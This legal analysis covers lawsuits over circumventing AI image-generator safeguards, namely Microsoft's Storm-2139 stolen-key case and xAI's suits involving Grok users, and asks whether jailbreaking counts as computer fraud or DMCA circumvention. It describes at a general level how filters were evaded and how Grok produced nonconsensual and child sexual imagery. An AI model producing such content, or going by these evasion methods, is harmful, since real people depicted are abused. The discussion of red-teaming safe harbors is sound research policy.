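Closing accounts does little to stop people who use stolen credentials. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its business customers' API keys to make forbidden images through the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Thieves had taken the keys, which are secret strings of characters that a developer's software sends with each request to identify the account.

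That December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia (case 1:24-cv-02323). Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in February, names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that the group ran a service that let people generate images with keys stolen from customers, at those customers' expense, and that its tools helped users evade Microsoft's filters. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

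Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139, and its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the members into the tools' creators, suppliers and users. The amended complaint covers seven users, whom Microsoft hadn't identified. Four of them allegedly made abusive images. The other three gained access with stolen keys but, as far as Microsoft could tell, made nothing that broke its rules. Microsoft sued them anyway because most of its claims depend on how people gained access, not on what they made.

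### Azure's rules and filters

Anyone who opens an Azure account has to accept Microsoft's customer agreement, which forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations" in a product. This includes safeguards, but it doesn't expressly cover failed attempts, which the agreement mentions only in its ban on reverse engineering. Customers are also responsible for any use by their end users that breaks the agreement.

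A separate code of conduct bans sexually explicit content, among other things, regardless of the customer's filter settings. It also requires customers to put strong limits on their applications' inputs and outputs and to look for fraudulent users.

Microsoft describes two main technical safeguards. The first is a set of filters that check both the prompt and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The filters rate content in each category at one of four levels, from safe to high. Customers can adjust the filters, but only customers approved by Microsoft get full control. A classifier that detects jailbreaks is optional. Microsoft also rewrites image prompts by default to make them safer.

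The second safeguard is abuse monitoring, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests. Microsoft stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, unless it has allowed the customer to switch monitoring off. Its employees may read any that are flagged. If employees confirm enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

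This procedure makes sense when the customer or one of its users is responsible. But if someone has stolen the customer's key, the email goes to the victim, so a company in Pennsylvania could receive a warning about pornographic images that nobody there had generated. The warning would still be useful because the company could then replace the key.

### Why Microsoft didn't sue for breach of contract

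Microsoft describes its contracts at length in the complaint, but none of its seven claims is for breach of contract. This is probably because the contracts were with the customers who owned the accounts, and the thieves hadn't agreed to anything by using a stolen key.

Masada wrote on Microsoft's behalf in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group had violated the company's acceptable use policy and code of conduct. The group could have violated these rules without ever accepting them, but in that case Microsoft couldn't sue it for breach of contract.

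A later case supports this explanation. internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* reports on a New York suit against people who allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold certificates that made malware look trustworthy. These defendants had opened the accounts themselves, and Microsoft did sue them for breach of contract. In May 2026 the court found Microsoft likely to succeed on its claims and granted a preliminary injunction. A user who jailbreaks a model through their own account has also accepted the provider's terms, which is why xAI could bring a contract claim against a Grok user.

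Microsoft treats the customers whose keys were stolen as victims, and suing them would be bad for business. In principle, it could have tried to blame them, because customers are responsible for their end users, but a thief hardly counts as a customer's end user.

### The seven claims

The table summarises what Microsoft alleges and whether a model provider could bring the same claim against a paying customer who jailbreaks the model through their own account.

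| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Would it fit a paying jailbreaker? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | The defendants entered Azure's computers without permission and caused damage and loss | Doubtful |
| Circumventing access controls (section 1201) | They got past measures that control access to Microsoft's copyrighted software | Doubtful |
| Supplying circumvention tools (section 1201) | They offered others tools made for that purpose | Doubtful, and only if the person supplied tools |
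| False designation of origin | They spread images with Microsoft's trademark in the hidden data | Rarely |
| Racketeering | They worked together in a pattern of fraud | Almost never |
| Trespass to chattels | They used and burdened Microsoft's computers without permission | Doubtful |
| Interference with contract | They drained customers' accounts and so disrupted Microsoft's contracts | Only in unusual cases |

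The claims vary by defendant. The three users who made nothing forbidden face four claims: computer fraud, circumvention, trespass and interference. The defendant in Hong Kong faces only the claims for racketeering and for supplying tools. Microsoft alleges that he adapted the group's software to work with what appear to be stolen Google keys.

Microsoft's trademark claim concerns the label that Azure attaches to each image to show which service made it. Microsoft argues that people who see its name there may think it approves of the image. This argument is awkward for Microsoft because the label is accurate and Microsoft's own system attached it. The group's tools could also remove the label, and an image without one can't mislead anyone in this way.

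The racketeering claim could be worth more because it allows triple damages and legal fees. But Microsoft has to show a pattern of crime, and the conduct it describes in most detail lasted less than two months, from 26 July to 17 September 2024. Microsoft therefore also alleges that the defendants had done similar things before and would probably start again if they got more keys.

### Whether computer fraud law reaches a paying user

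The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, creates criminal offences and lets victims sue. The question of permission is easy in Microsoft's case, because neither Microsoft nor its customers had allowed the defendants to use the keys.

Microsoft also has to prove that it lost at least $5,000 within a year. It says its staff and lawyers spent months investigating and repairing the problem, which should easily be enough.

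Damage may be harder to prove. The provision Microsoft chose requires damage as well as loss, and the CFAA defines damage as impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. An image generator that produces a forbidden picture is arguably still working. Microsoft could point out that the thieves used up service that customers had paid for, but it isn't clear that this impairs availability in the sense the law intends.

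A paying user is in a very different position, mainly because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, searched a police database for a licence plate in exchange for money. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access, and he received 18 months in prison.

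The Supreme Court reversed Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his bad motive didn't matter. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test because a person either may enter an area or may not.

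The Court was partly worried that if breaking a computer policy were a federal crime, ordinary people could be criminals, such as an employee who read the news on a work computer. It also objected that guilt would depend on how an employer had worded its policy.

Under the Court's gates-up-or-down test, someone who uses a stolen API key has gone through a gate that was down for them. As Lawfare notes, the Court also linked its test to the CFAA's ban on selling passwords, and an API key works much like a password. At the other extreme, a paying user who asks for erotica and gets it from a model that doesn't refuse has broken the provider's terms but hasn't bypassed any barrier, so computer fraud law probably doesn't apply.

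It isn't certain, because the Court didn't decide what can count as a gate. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reports that the scholar Orin Kerr had urged the Court to count only technological limits, and that the Court left the point open. A provider might therefore write "you have no access to this service for erotic purposes" into its contract and argue that the contract is a gate. The digital rights group EFF thinks such drafting won't easily work, because the Court rejected the government's similar attempt to turn a rule about using a database into a rule about accessing it.

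The harder case is a paying user who writes a jailbreak that defeats a filter. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that this is access without authorisation, because the code limits which content the system may produce and the user knowingly bypasses that limit. Kilovaty compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into a website to make its database reveal or change records.

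Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, are less sure. They agree that someone with no right to use a model would almost surely be liable for extracting information from it with a crafted prompt. But if the user already has access, they think liability depends on whether the prompt box, the hidden instructions and the model are separate "areas" of the computer. Parts of *Van Buren* suggest that a person has to enter another area, and a jailbreaker only types into a box they are allowed to use. Albert and colleagues compare this to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Other parts suggest that obtaining off-limits information is enough, which would support Kilovaty's argument.

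The narrower reading seems better for ordinary jailbreaks. SQL injection usually exposes existing records that the attacker has no right to see, whereas a user who tricks a model into writing a violent scene gets text that didn't exist until the model wrote it. Kilovaty replies, correctly, that generated information is still information, but that doesn't show the text came from a closed part of the computer. The broader reading would also revive the Supreme Court's worry, because coaxing a chatbot into swearing could be a federal crime at one company and legal at another with a looser filter. A jailbreak that made a model reveal another customer's private files would be much closer to hacking.

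Even if a court agreed with Kilovaty, a provider might not be able to bring the same claim as Microsoft. Albert and colleagues point out that the provision Microsoft used covers people who had no authorisation at all, not people who exceeded the authorisation they had. A provider suing a paying user would probably have to rely on a different part of the CFAA.

### Whether a filter protects a copyrighted work

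Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids supplying tools designed mainly for that purpose. Congress was thinking largely of measures such as the encryption on films. In Microsoft's suit, the copyrighted work is Microsoft's software, including the programs that process requests and run the filters.

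Microsoft describes two kinds of circumvention. It says the defendants used stolen keys to get into the software and technical means to get around the filters. A court could easily accept one allegation and reject the other.

The key requirement fits the legal definition of an access control better. A measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires someone to apply information with the copyright owner's authority to gain access to the work. Microsoft's system requires a key. The defendants' best answer is that using a stolen key isn't circumvention, because the system accepts the key just as it was designed to. Federal trial courts have split on this argument in cases about other people's passwords. That may be why Microsoft also stresses that the defendants manipulated their requests to look genuine.

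The filters are much harder to describe as access controls. Microsoft expressly says that its key system "effectively controls access" to its software, but says of the filters only that by getting around them, the defendants reached parts of the software that would otherwise have been closed.

Microsoft could develop this into a decent argument. If the filter stops a prompt, the programs that would have made the image never run, so the filter does control whether a particular request reaches them. But any customer can reach the same programs by asking for a permitted image, such as an astronaut on a horse. The filter limits what people can make with the software and doesn't keep them away from it. Similarly, a customer who tricks a copy shop clerk into copying banknotes may have committed a crime, but hasn't broken into the shop.

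A provider would gain little by arguing instead that the protected work is the forbidden image or text, because US copyright law requires a human author and the provider often wouldn't own any copyright in the model's output. Microsoft doesn't claim copyright in the images. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether section 1201 requires a connection with copyright infringement. In a court that required one, a jailbreaker who copied no protected software or text would have a further defence.

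The total damages depend heavily on how the court counts violations. Section 1201 lets a court award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proof of the owner's losses. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts and, separately, at least 2,500 instances of supplying tools. The last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that the group used 20 stolen keys.

| What the court counts | Lowest award | Highest award |
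|---|---|---|
| 2,500 acts of circumvention | $500,000 | $6.25 million |
| The same acts, plus 2,500 instances of supplying tools | $1 million | $12.5 million |
| One act for each of 20 stolen keys | $4,000 | $50,000 |

A court might refuse to award both amounts in the second row if it thought they compensated Microsoft twice for the same images. Microsoft would also have to choose between these statutory damages and actual damages. In the list of requests at the end of its complaint, it asks for actual damages and the defendants' profits but doesn't mention statutory damages.

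If filters counted as access controls, the same figures would apply to much less serious conduct. A hobbyist who bypassed a chatbot's filter 40 times would owe between $8,000 and $100,000, even if the provider had lost nothing. This is a good reason for courts to read section 1201 narrowly, and partly why researchers have asked for an exemption from it.

### Interfering with someone else's contract

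The claim for interference with contract lets Microsoft use its customer agreements against people who never signed them. Microsoft alleges that the defendants knew about the agreements, stole the customers' account information and spent the money in their accounts, so the customers couldn't get the service they had paid for.

A model provider could try a similar argument when an application's terms omit the rule against jailbreaks, as in the earlier example. Anthropic might argue that the user's jailbreak caused the developer to break its promise to follow Anthropic's rules.

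Such a claim would rarely succeed against an ordinary user. The provider would generally have to show that the user knew about the developer's contract and either meant to disrupt it or knew that disruption was practically certain. Most people who save a jailbreak in a character description want a more violent story and don't know what the developer agreed to. They also haven't stolen money, and theft is the strongest part of Microsoft's claim.

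Someone who sells jailbreaks for a named application is a more realistic target, particularly after a warning. If the provider writes to the seller, quotes the developer's contract and explains that the jailbreaks breach it, the seller can't easily claim ignorance later. Such a letter costs little, so a provider should send one before considering a lawsuit.

### The seizure and what followed

Microsoft filed the case under seal, and the court made it public in January 2025, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). Secrecy mattered because people who know a seizure is coming can move their website and delete their records.

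The court first issued a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant before the defendants can respond. The order allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group used. In CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company could then redirect the site's traffic to its own servers and study it. Microsoft also obtained expedited discovery, which let it demand evidence earlier than usual, and took steps to preserve evidence wherever the group's systems were running. The court later granted a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends.

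An American court can do this even when most of the defendants live abroad, if companies within its jurisdiction run the infrastructure. Microsoft told the court that the organisations managing all .org and .net addresses are based in Reston, Virginia, and that the group had used both kinds of address. It also said that the group had copied images to a computer in Virginia.

Before the seizure, Microsoft had already cancelled and replaced the stolen keys it knew about. This was faster than going to court and probably did more to protect the customers they belonged to, but it couldn't stop a group from stealing more keys. In the New York case, the defendants carried on after Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates, which internetcases reports as one of the court's reasons for stepping in.

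By February 2025, the case had also helped Microsoft identify several of the people involved, including two in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida. Microsoft withheld those two names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to bring them again. It was preparing to refer suspects to the police in the United States and elsewhere.

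When the court unsealed the case, people in the group's chat channels began guessing who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to blame other members. Microsoft presents these reactions as proof of a powerful deterrent. They suggest that some members were frightened, but Microsoft gave no figures on whether fewer people stole keys afterwards. Emails from suspects blaming others are also poor evidence until someone checks them.

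Almost two years after Microsoft filed the case, there is no sign of a final result. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list updated in mid-2026, says that the company seized the group's domains and cut off its revenue. It mentions no judgment or arrest, although it reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from other cases. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a listing of the court docket, shows no outcome either. Its title omits the four named defendants, but this alone doesn't show that the court dismissed them.

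The case may well end without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two unidentified defendants in an earlier suit. A court can grant a default judgment when defendants don't respond, and people in Iran or Vietnam have little reason to defend themselves in Virginia. Microsoft would then have a permanent injunction against the group, and perhaps an award of damages that it would struggle to collect. Other providers would learn little about whether a filter is an access control, because a judge who grants a default judgment generally accepts the facts in the complaint without hearing the other side.

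## xAI's suit against a Grok user

xAI, now SpaceXSI, sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man, over images he allegedly made with Grok. xAI says it had a contract with Harwood, unlike Microsoft, which had none with the people who stole its customers' keys. Harwood used xAI's own product rather than another company's application, so any promise he made about Grok's safeguards was directly to xAI.

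### What xAI alleges

xAI filed its 12-page complaint on 14 July 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas. It accuses Harwood of opening several accounts under false identities, "despite expressly agreeing" to follow its terms and acceptable use policy, according to Al Jazeera's *xAI sues user for exploiting AI tool to sexualise minors*. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) gives the alleged dates, from 8 December 2025 to 18 February 2026. During that time, xAI says, Harwood uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts and asked Grok for sexual images and videos of them. Grok often refused, and he allegedly kept sending altered requests. xAI calls these "misleading prompts" that he designed to circumvent Grok's safeguards.

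No court is known to have ruled on these allegations. Police arrested Harwood in February, and he faces eight state charges of sexually exploiting minors in a separate criminal case. A conviction at trial would help xAI a lot, because a defendant usually can't reopen in a civil case what a criminal jury has decided. While the criminal case is pending, Harwood has good reason to say little in the Texas civil case, since prosecutors could use his answers. He hadn't responded publicly when the news outlet The Next Web covered the complaint in July.

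xAI wants a declaration that Harwood broke its terms, an unspecified amount of damages and an order permanently barring him from Grok. It also wants him to pay its costs if any of the people in the images sue it.

According to the complaint, as quoted in Brittain (2026), *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, xAI had also suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to NCMEC, which led to at least 244 arrests. That is about 377 reports a day, and roughly 300 reports for every arrest. The low ratio of arrests to reports doesn't show that most reports were useless, because police may still be working on many of them and several can concern the same person.

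A count of reports also doesn't show what they contained. In a suit against xAI, a woman known as Jane Doe 4 alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photo of her at age 11. She says xAI reported him but attached only the original photo, and didn't respond when police asked for the generated images and his IP address. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* quotes her allegations and long passages of the Harwood complaint.

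### Proving the promise and the breach

Texas law governs xAI's terms. Under that law, a company seeking damages for breach of contract generally has to prove that a valid contract existed, that the company met its own obligations under it, that the defendant broke it and that the breach caused a loss.

The best proof of a contract with a user is a record that the user clicked "I agree", together with a copy of the screen as it looked that day. A false name doesn't free Harwood from the contract, but xAI has to connect him to the accounts, for example through payment records or the devices he used.

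xAI is already having trouble with this kind of evidence in San José, where four people are suing it over sexual images that Grok made of them. xAI wants that case moved to Texas. It says the three plaintiffs who use X, the social network that offers Grok, each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about updated terms and carried on using their accounts. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports the reply of the plaintiffs' lawyers, who say xAI hasn't produced a screenshot of either sign-up screen or specified who saw which. One plaintiff joined in 2009, under terms that didn't bind users to later versions.

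"Got it" is also weaker evidence of agreement than "I agree", because it might only mean that the user has seen the notice. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told KQED that courts are inconsistent about updated terms and that the details of the interface "matter a ton". xAI should have fewer problems with Harwood's accounts if he opened them recently and had to accept the terms to do so.

xAI also has to sue under the right version. According to Visualping's *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms*, the company updated its consumer terms in November 2025, about a month before the alleged conduct began. The indemnity clause that xAI quotes in its complaint is worded differently from the one in its June 2025 terms and the one in its April 2026 terms. It may come from the November version, but xAI would have to show that.

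In the complaint, xAI lists "undressing or nudifying real persons" among the activities it forbids, but those words don't appear in its acceptable use policy of January 2025. If xAI added them after February 2026, it can't enforce them retroactively against Harwood. But this defence will probably fail, because the older policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children.

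X's terms, not xAI's, govern the use of Grok on X. Since January 2026, they have named "jailbreaking" as a form of misuse, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. A person who enters the same prompt on X and on xAI's own service may therefore break two differently worded contracts.

The term also has to be clear enough for a court to apply, and a ban on sexualising children is among the clearest. A ban on circumventing safeguards is more open to dispute. The January 2025 policy prohibited users from circumventing them without xAI's "official blessing". The current policy, from August 2026, requires written consent and separately bans jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection.

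In the passage Techdirt quotes, xAI spells out two breaches, both about content. It says Harwood violated people's privacy or publicity rights and created child sexual abuse material. It uses the alleged circumvention mostly to show that he acted deliberately. This approach is sensible, because if the output was forbidden anyway, xAI doesn't have to persuade a judge that rewording a request counts as circumvention. The refusals are still useful evidence, since someone Grok has refused many times can hardly claim to have thought the request was allowed.

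The wording of the circumvention rule would matter more if Grok had refused every request, because "Don't circumvent safeguards" doesn't clearly cover a failed attempt. According to Brittain's summary, Harwood "tried" to make explicit images of adults and minors and did make sexual images of adults, but xAI alleges in the passage on breach that he also made material depicting children. For refused requests, xAI might have to rely on its general ban on using Grok for illegal or abusive activities.

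A user might argue that xAI invited such images, because Elon Musk, who runs the company, had Grok put his head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect", according to Techdirt. This argument is hopeless for images of children. A user who made a similar picture of an adult friend as a joke might fairly say that the rule seemed not to cover it, but xAI's terms exclude comments by its representatives from the contract, and Musk's joke about himself gives nobody permission to undress other people.

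### What a jailbreak costs the provider

xAI says Harwood exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage". Both could be expensive, but a provider has to prove how much of the expense one user caused.

| Possible loss | Can the provider prove the amount? | Did this user cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the images | Yes, but it's usually small | Yes |
| Staff time spent on the account | Yes, if staff recorded their hours | Yes |
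| Repairs to the safeguard | Yes | Partly, because other users had probably found the same weakness |
| Lawsuits by people in the images | Only after someone sues | Yes, unless the provider's own design is to blame |
| Lost customers and reputation | With difficulty | Hard to separate from everyone else's conduct |

The last row is especially difficult for xAI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days in December and January, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. If the scandal cost xAI $100 million and one user made 300 of those images, that user's proportional share would be $10,000. A court might reject even this figure as guesswork, because customers didn't leave over any particular 300 images.

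The amount of damages also affects where a provider can sue, because a federal court can normally hear a contract dispute between people from different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. Texas law lets a party that wins a contract claim recover reasonable lawyers' fees, but generally only if it also wins some damages. A provider could try to avoid these problems by setting a fixed sum for each breach in its terms. Courts enforce such a sum if it's a reasonable forecast of a loss that is hard to measure, but not if it's a punishment.

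Harwood could also argue that xAI made its own losses worse. Someone who suffers a breach can't recover losses that reasonable steps would have prevented. The alleged conduct lasted more than ten weeks. If xAI's records show dozens of refused requests in the first week, the company will have to explain why it left the accounts open for the rest of that time.

These limits also partly address Techdirt's worry that xAI could now sue anyone for breaking any part of its terms. xAI could in principle sue a person who tricks Grok into swearing, but the breach would have cost it almost nothing, and it would spend far more on the case than it could win. The threat of a suit may still frighten people, because defending even a weak claim in Texas is expensive for someone who lives elsewhere.

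xAI has most to gain from the indemnity. The clause it quotes covers all claims and expenses "in any way related to" a user's access, content or violations, including claims that users' images invaded someone's privacy. The company's own liability to users is much narrower. Under SpaceXSI's consumer terms of October 2026, a user who has paid $360 can normally recover no more than $360, while the same user's indemnity has no limit.

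The request may be premature. In July, Techdirt saw no sign that any of Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI, and courts are often reluctant to decide who must pay for a lawsuit that hasn't been filed. Harwood, who is paying for a criminal defence, may also be unable to cover a large judgment.

Texas law creates a more serious problem for xAI. Texas courts require a contract to state specifically and conspicuously that one party will pay for the other's own negligence, and they apply a similar rule to claims over defective products. xAI describes its clause as "clear and conspicuous", but the wording it quotes doesn't mention negligence or defects. If a victim sued xAI for negligence in Grok's safeguards, Harwood could argue that he owes nothing for that claim. People suing xAI are already making claims of this kind.

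### An order to stay away

xAI can close Harwood's accounts without a judge, and its terms already bar anyone it has removed from coming back. A court order would add a penalty for returning. If Harwood opened another account under a false name after the court had barred him, he could face fines or jail for contempt of court. xAI wouldn't have to prove what he made with Grok, or that it lost any money.

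Federal courts usually grant a permanent injunction only if the claimant faces harm that money can't repair. They also weigh the hardship to each side and consider the public interest. xAI's difficulty in calculating its reputational loss supports an injunction, because money can't easily repair harm that nobody can measure. Barring one man from one chatbot is also a small hardship compared with the risk to the people in the images.

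xAI still has to show that the harm is likely to happen again. The alleged false identities help, since they suggest that closing his accounts might not keep him away. On the other hand, he has been under arrest or awaiting trial since February, and xAI waited almost five months after the last alleged upload before it sued. Judges notice delay. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports that when the company challenged Minnesota's law against "nudify" apps, a judge asked why it had taken three months to sue if the matter was so urgent. Delay counts most against emergency orders, so it may do less damage to a request for a permanent one.

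An injunction binds only the defendant and people who knowingly help the defendant break it. xAI would have to identify the owners of all 52,222 suspended accounts before it could get injunctions against them. Lawsuits therefore make sense for the few people who are dangerous, likely to return, and already identified by the police or the provider. For everyone else, a provider has to rely on suspensions and better safeguards.

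### Whether Grok is a neutral tool

In the complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). The argument has some force because, if the allegations are true, Harwood chose the photographs, wrote the requests and continued after Grok had refused him. People who misuse a camera or a photo editor are responsible for what they make, and Techdirt's Mike Masnick has long argued that users should generally answer for their own violations.

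But xAI also says that Grok refused, which doesn't fit well with calling it neutral, because a camera can't refuse to take a picture. xAI decides which requests Grok accepts, and the refusals show that Grok could recognise at least some of these as forbidden. Tech Brew points out that xAI launched a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images and videos in August 2025. The company had therefore chosen to allow some sexual content, and had to make sure that users couldn't extend it to real people and children.

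The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) raises a related difficulty. By xAI's own account, Harwood kept rephrasing his prompts, which takes persistence but little skill. The harder xAI argues that he got past its safeguards, the more it helps people who say the safeguards were weak, and their lawyers can now quote xAI's complaint.

Those people have filed many suits. A class action from 23 January alleges that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls and failed to prevent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Open Class Actions' *Class Action Filed Against xAI* lists precautions that xAI allegedly neglected though competitors took them, including removing sexual and abusive content from the training data, having outside experts attack the system before release, and properly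 screening users' prompts. After the public complained, xAI limited the feature on X to paying users. The plaintiffs call this a way to make more money from the women xAI had harmed, according to Tech Policy Press.

Others are suing over images of children. According to OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a survivor of child sexual abuse sued in California in September, alleging that Grok had used real images of her abuse to generate new ones. Baltimore has sued under consumer protection law, and the British MP Jess Asato has brought a claim in London.

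xAI's best reply is that a determined abuser would have used another tool. Jane Doe 4's case is evidence against this. Police told her that her stepfather chose Grok because it responded to his prompts more readily than other models did, her lawyer told NPR (2026). This is third-hand, and the stepfather has died, so it may be hard to prove. If it's true, better safeguards might at least have made the abuse slower and smaller in scale.

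xAI has already argued in an Amsterdam court that nobody could guarantee a system against abuse and that malicious users were responsible. Robert King Law Firm (2026), which represents people with claims against xAI, reports that in March the court nevertheless threatened a fine of €100,000 for each day that xAI went on generating nude images of people without their consent. A company should take the precautions its competitors take, even though xAI is surely right that no safeguard is perfect.

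American courts also have to decide whether Section 230 applies. This law broadly protects online companies from liability for what other people post, but Grok itself produces the images that users ask for. xAI's terms label both prompts and outputs "User Content", which fits the idea that the user is the author. The label binds users who accepted the terms, but a person in the picture may never have agreed to them, so it doesn't determine what that person can claim.

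xAI has steadily assigned more responsibility to users. In June 2025 its terms made them responsible for User Content. By April 2026 users also had to "accept liability" for it. The October 2026 terms add that users are solely responsible for the effects of using the service, "including ensuring appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring are in place". That might be reasonable for a bank that builds a product on Grok, but an ordinary person with a phone can't test or monitor an image model. A court is unlikely to let xAI escape a victim's claim because a user agreed to take on that work.

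A judgment against Harwood would establish that he broke a promise to xAI, but it wouldn't bind the people in the images or settle who is to blame. A driver who speeds is at fault even if the car has bad brakes, though the manufacturer may be at fault too, and the same seems true here. Harwood's alleged conduct is no less serious because Grok's safeguards were weak, and his guilt wouldn't show that they were adequate.

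### Grok inside other companies' applications

In March 2026, three victims sued xAI in California over abuse material that users had made from their photographs. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), allege that xAI knowingly profited from such images, partly by licensing its technology to third-party applications. Jane Doe 4 joined the class action in July.

If Harwood had used one of those applications, xAI couldn't have brought the same claim against him, because under its business terms only the developer has a contract with xAI and is responsible for the users. xAI also might not have known his name.

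Those terms allocate costs between xAI and the developer. They don't take away a victim's right to sue xAI, because the victim never accepted them. If a court held xAI liable, the company could ask the developer to reimburse it, but the developer might not have enough money.

How much xAI can fairly blame a developer depends on who weakened the safeguards. If xAI supplied a filter that blocked sexual images of real people and the developer found a way to switch it off, the developer deserves most of the blame. If xAI licensed a model that readily made such images, the developer didn't remove a safeguard and users didn't have to circumvent one. The plaintiffs allege something close to the second case. They say xAI refused to adopt the industry's standard precautions against child sexual abuse material.

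xAI also chooses its business customers. It can ask what an application is for before granting access, and it can watch for an account that sends thousands of requests to undress people. Its current policy forbids running websites that sell forbidden outputs. A rule like that protects people only if the company enforces it, and a provider that kept collecting fees from an obvious nudify service would struggle to present itself as the victim of that service's users.

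### Suing someone for suing

In January 2026, xAI sued Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, in Texas on a different kind of contract claim. St. Clair had already sued xAI in New York over sexual images that Grok made of her, and xAI filed its suit on the day her case moved to federal court. She argues that Grok is unreasonably dangerous as designed and, as The Verge reports, that its output is "xAI's own creation".

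xAI doesn't accuse St. Clair of jailbreaking Grok or making forbidden images. It says she broke its terms by suing in New York, because they require users to bring disputes in certain Texas courts. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) reports that in April she asked the Texas court to dismiss the case as "jurisdictional bullying". xAI has asked the judge, Reed O'Connor, to keep it alive. O'Connor also has the Harwood case.

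| | Harwood | St. Clair |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged breach | Making forbidden images | Suing in New York |
| How xAI says the person agreed | By expressly accepting the terms | By using Grok, including to ask for the images' removal |
| Likely loss to xAI | Investigation, reputation, possible claims by victims | The cost of defending itself in New York |
| What a win would give xAI | Damages, reimbursement and a ban | A better chance of having the dispute heard in Texas |

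The argument that the user agreed to the terms is much weaker against St. Clair. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* reports that an employee on X's safety team said St. Clair accepted xAI's terms by asking Grok to remove the images. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, replies that St. Clair had little choice, because the images would otherwise have stayed online. Goldberg seems right about those requests, since St. Clair was asking xAI to stop harming her, not choosing to use its services. However, xAI wouldn't need to rely on the requests if St. Clair had already accepted the terms when she opened an account.

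Courts often enforce clauses like this one. xAI says three federal judges in Northern California have enforced X's Texas clause. In October 2025, a California court relied on it to transfer an AI developer's antitrust case, according to Law360's *Eliza Labs, Inc. et al v. X Corporation* (2025). The clause in xAI's terms also covers disputes about other people's content, so a user may have to sue in Texas if a stranger alters their photograph. A victim who never opened an account can sue wherever the law ordinarily allows.

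Under the October 2026 terms, a user who successfully challenges the Texas clause has to go to arbitration, and the arbitrator can't grant an injunction. St. Clair asked the New York court for an order to stop Grok from making more images of her. A user bound by the new terms who wanted the same order would do better to accept the Texas clause.

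## People who test safeguards in good faith

A tester has to ask Grok to undress a stranger in a photograph to find out whether it will. If Grok refuses, the tester has to reword the request, because an abuser would. xAI accuses Harwood of doing much the same thing. Requiring intent in a circumvention clause doesn't exempt the tester, who also means to get past the safeguard.

### What testers stand to lose

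Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that such terms discourage research the public needs. They compared seven companies' policies and drew on their own and their colleagues' experience. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work, but withheld most of the details to keep people anonymous.

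In one public case, Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, helped show that Midjourney's image generator had what he and Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his accounts without warning or refunds.

A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects that need the same account. According to the paper, researchers therefore choose milder subjects, such as text instead of images, or share a serious flaw only with people they know. Many prefer models they can download and run themselves, such as Meta's Llama 2, because nobody can close their account for testing them.

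This evidence shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The researchers collected it through informal discussions, mostly with people who had gone ahead with their tests. They acknowledge that this leaves out anyone who gave up before testing.

### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

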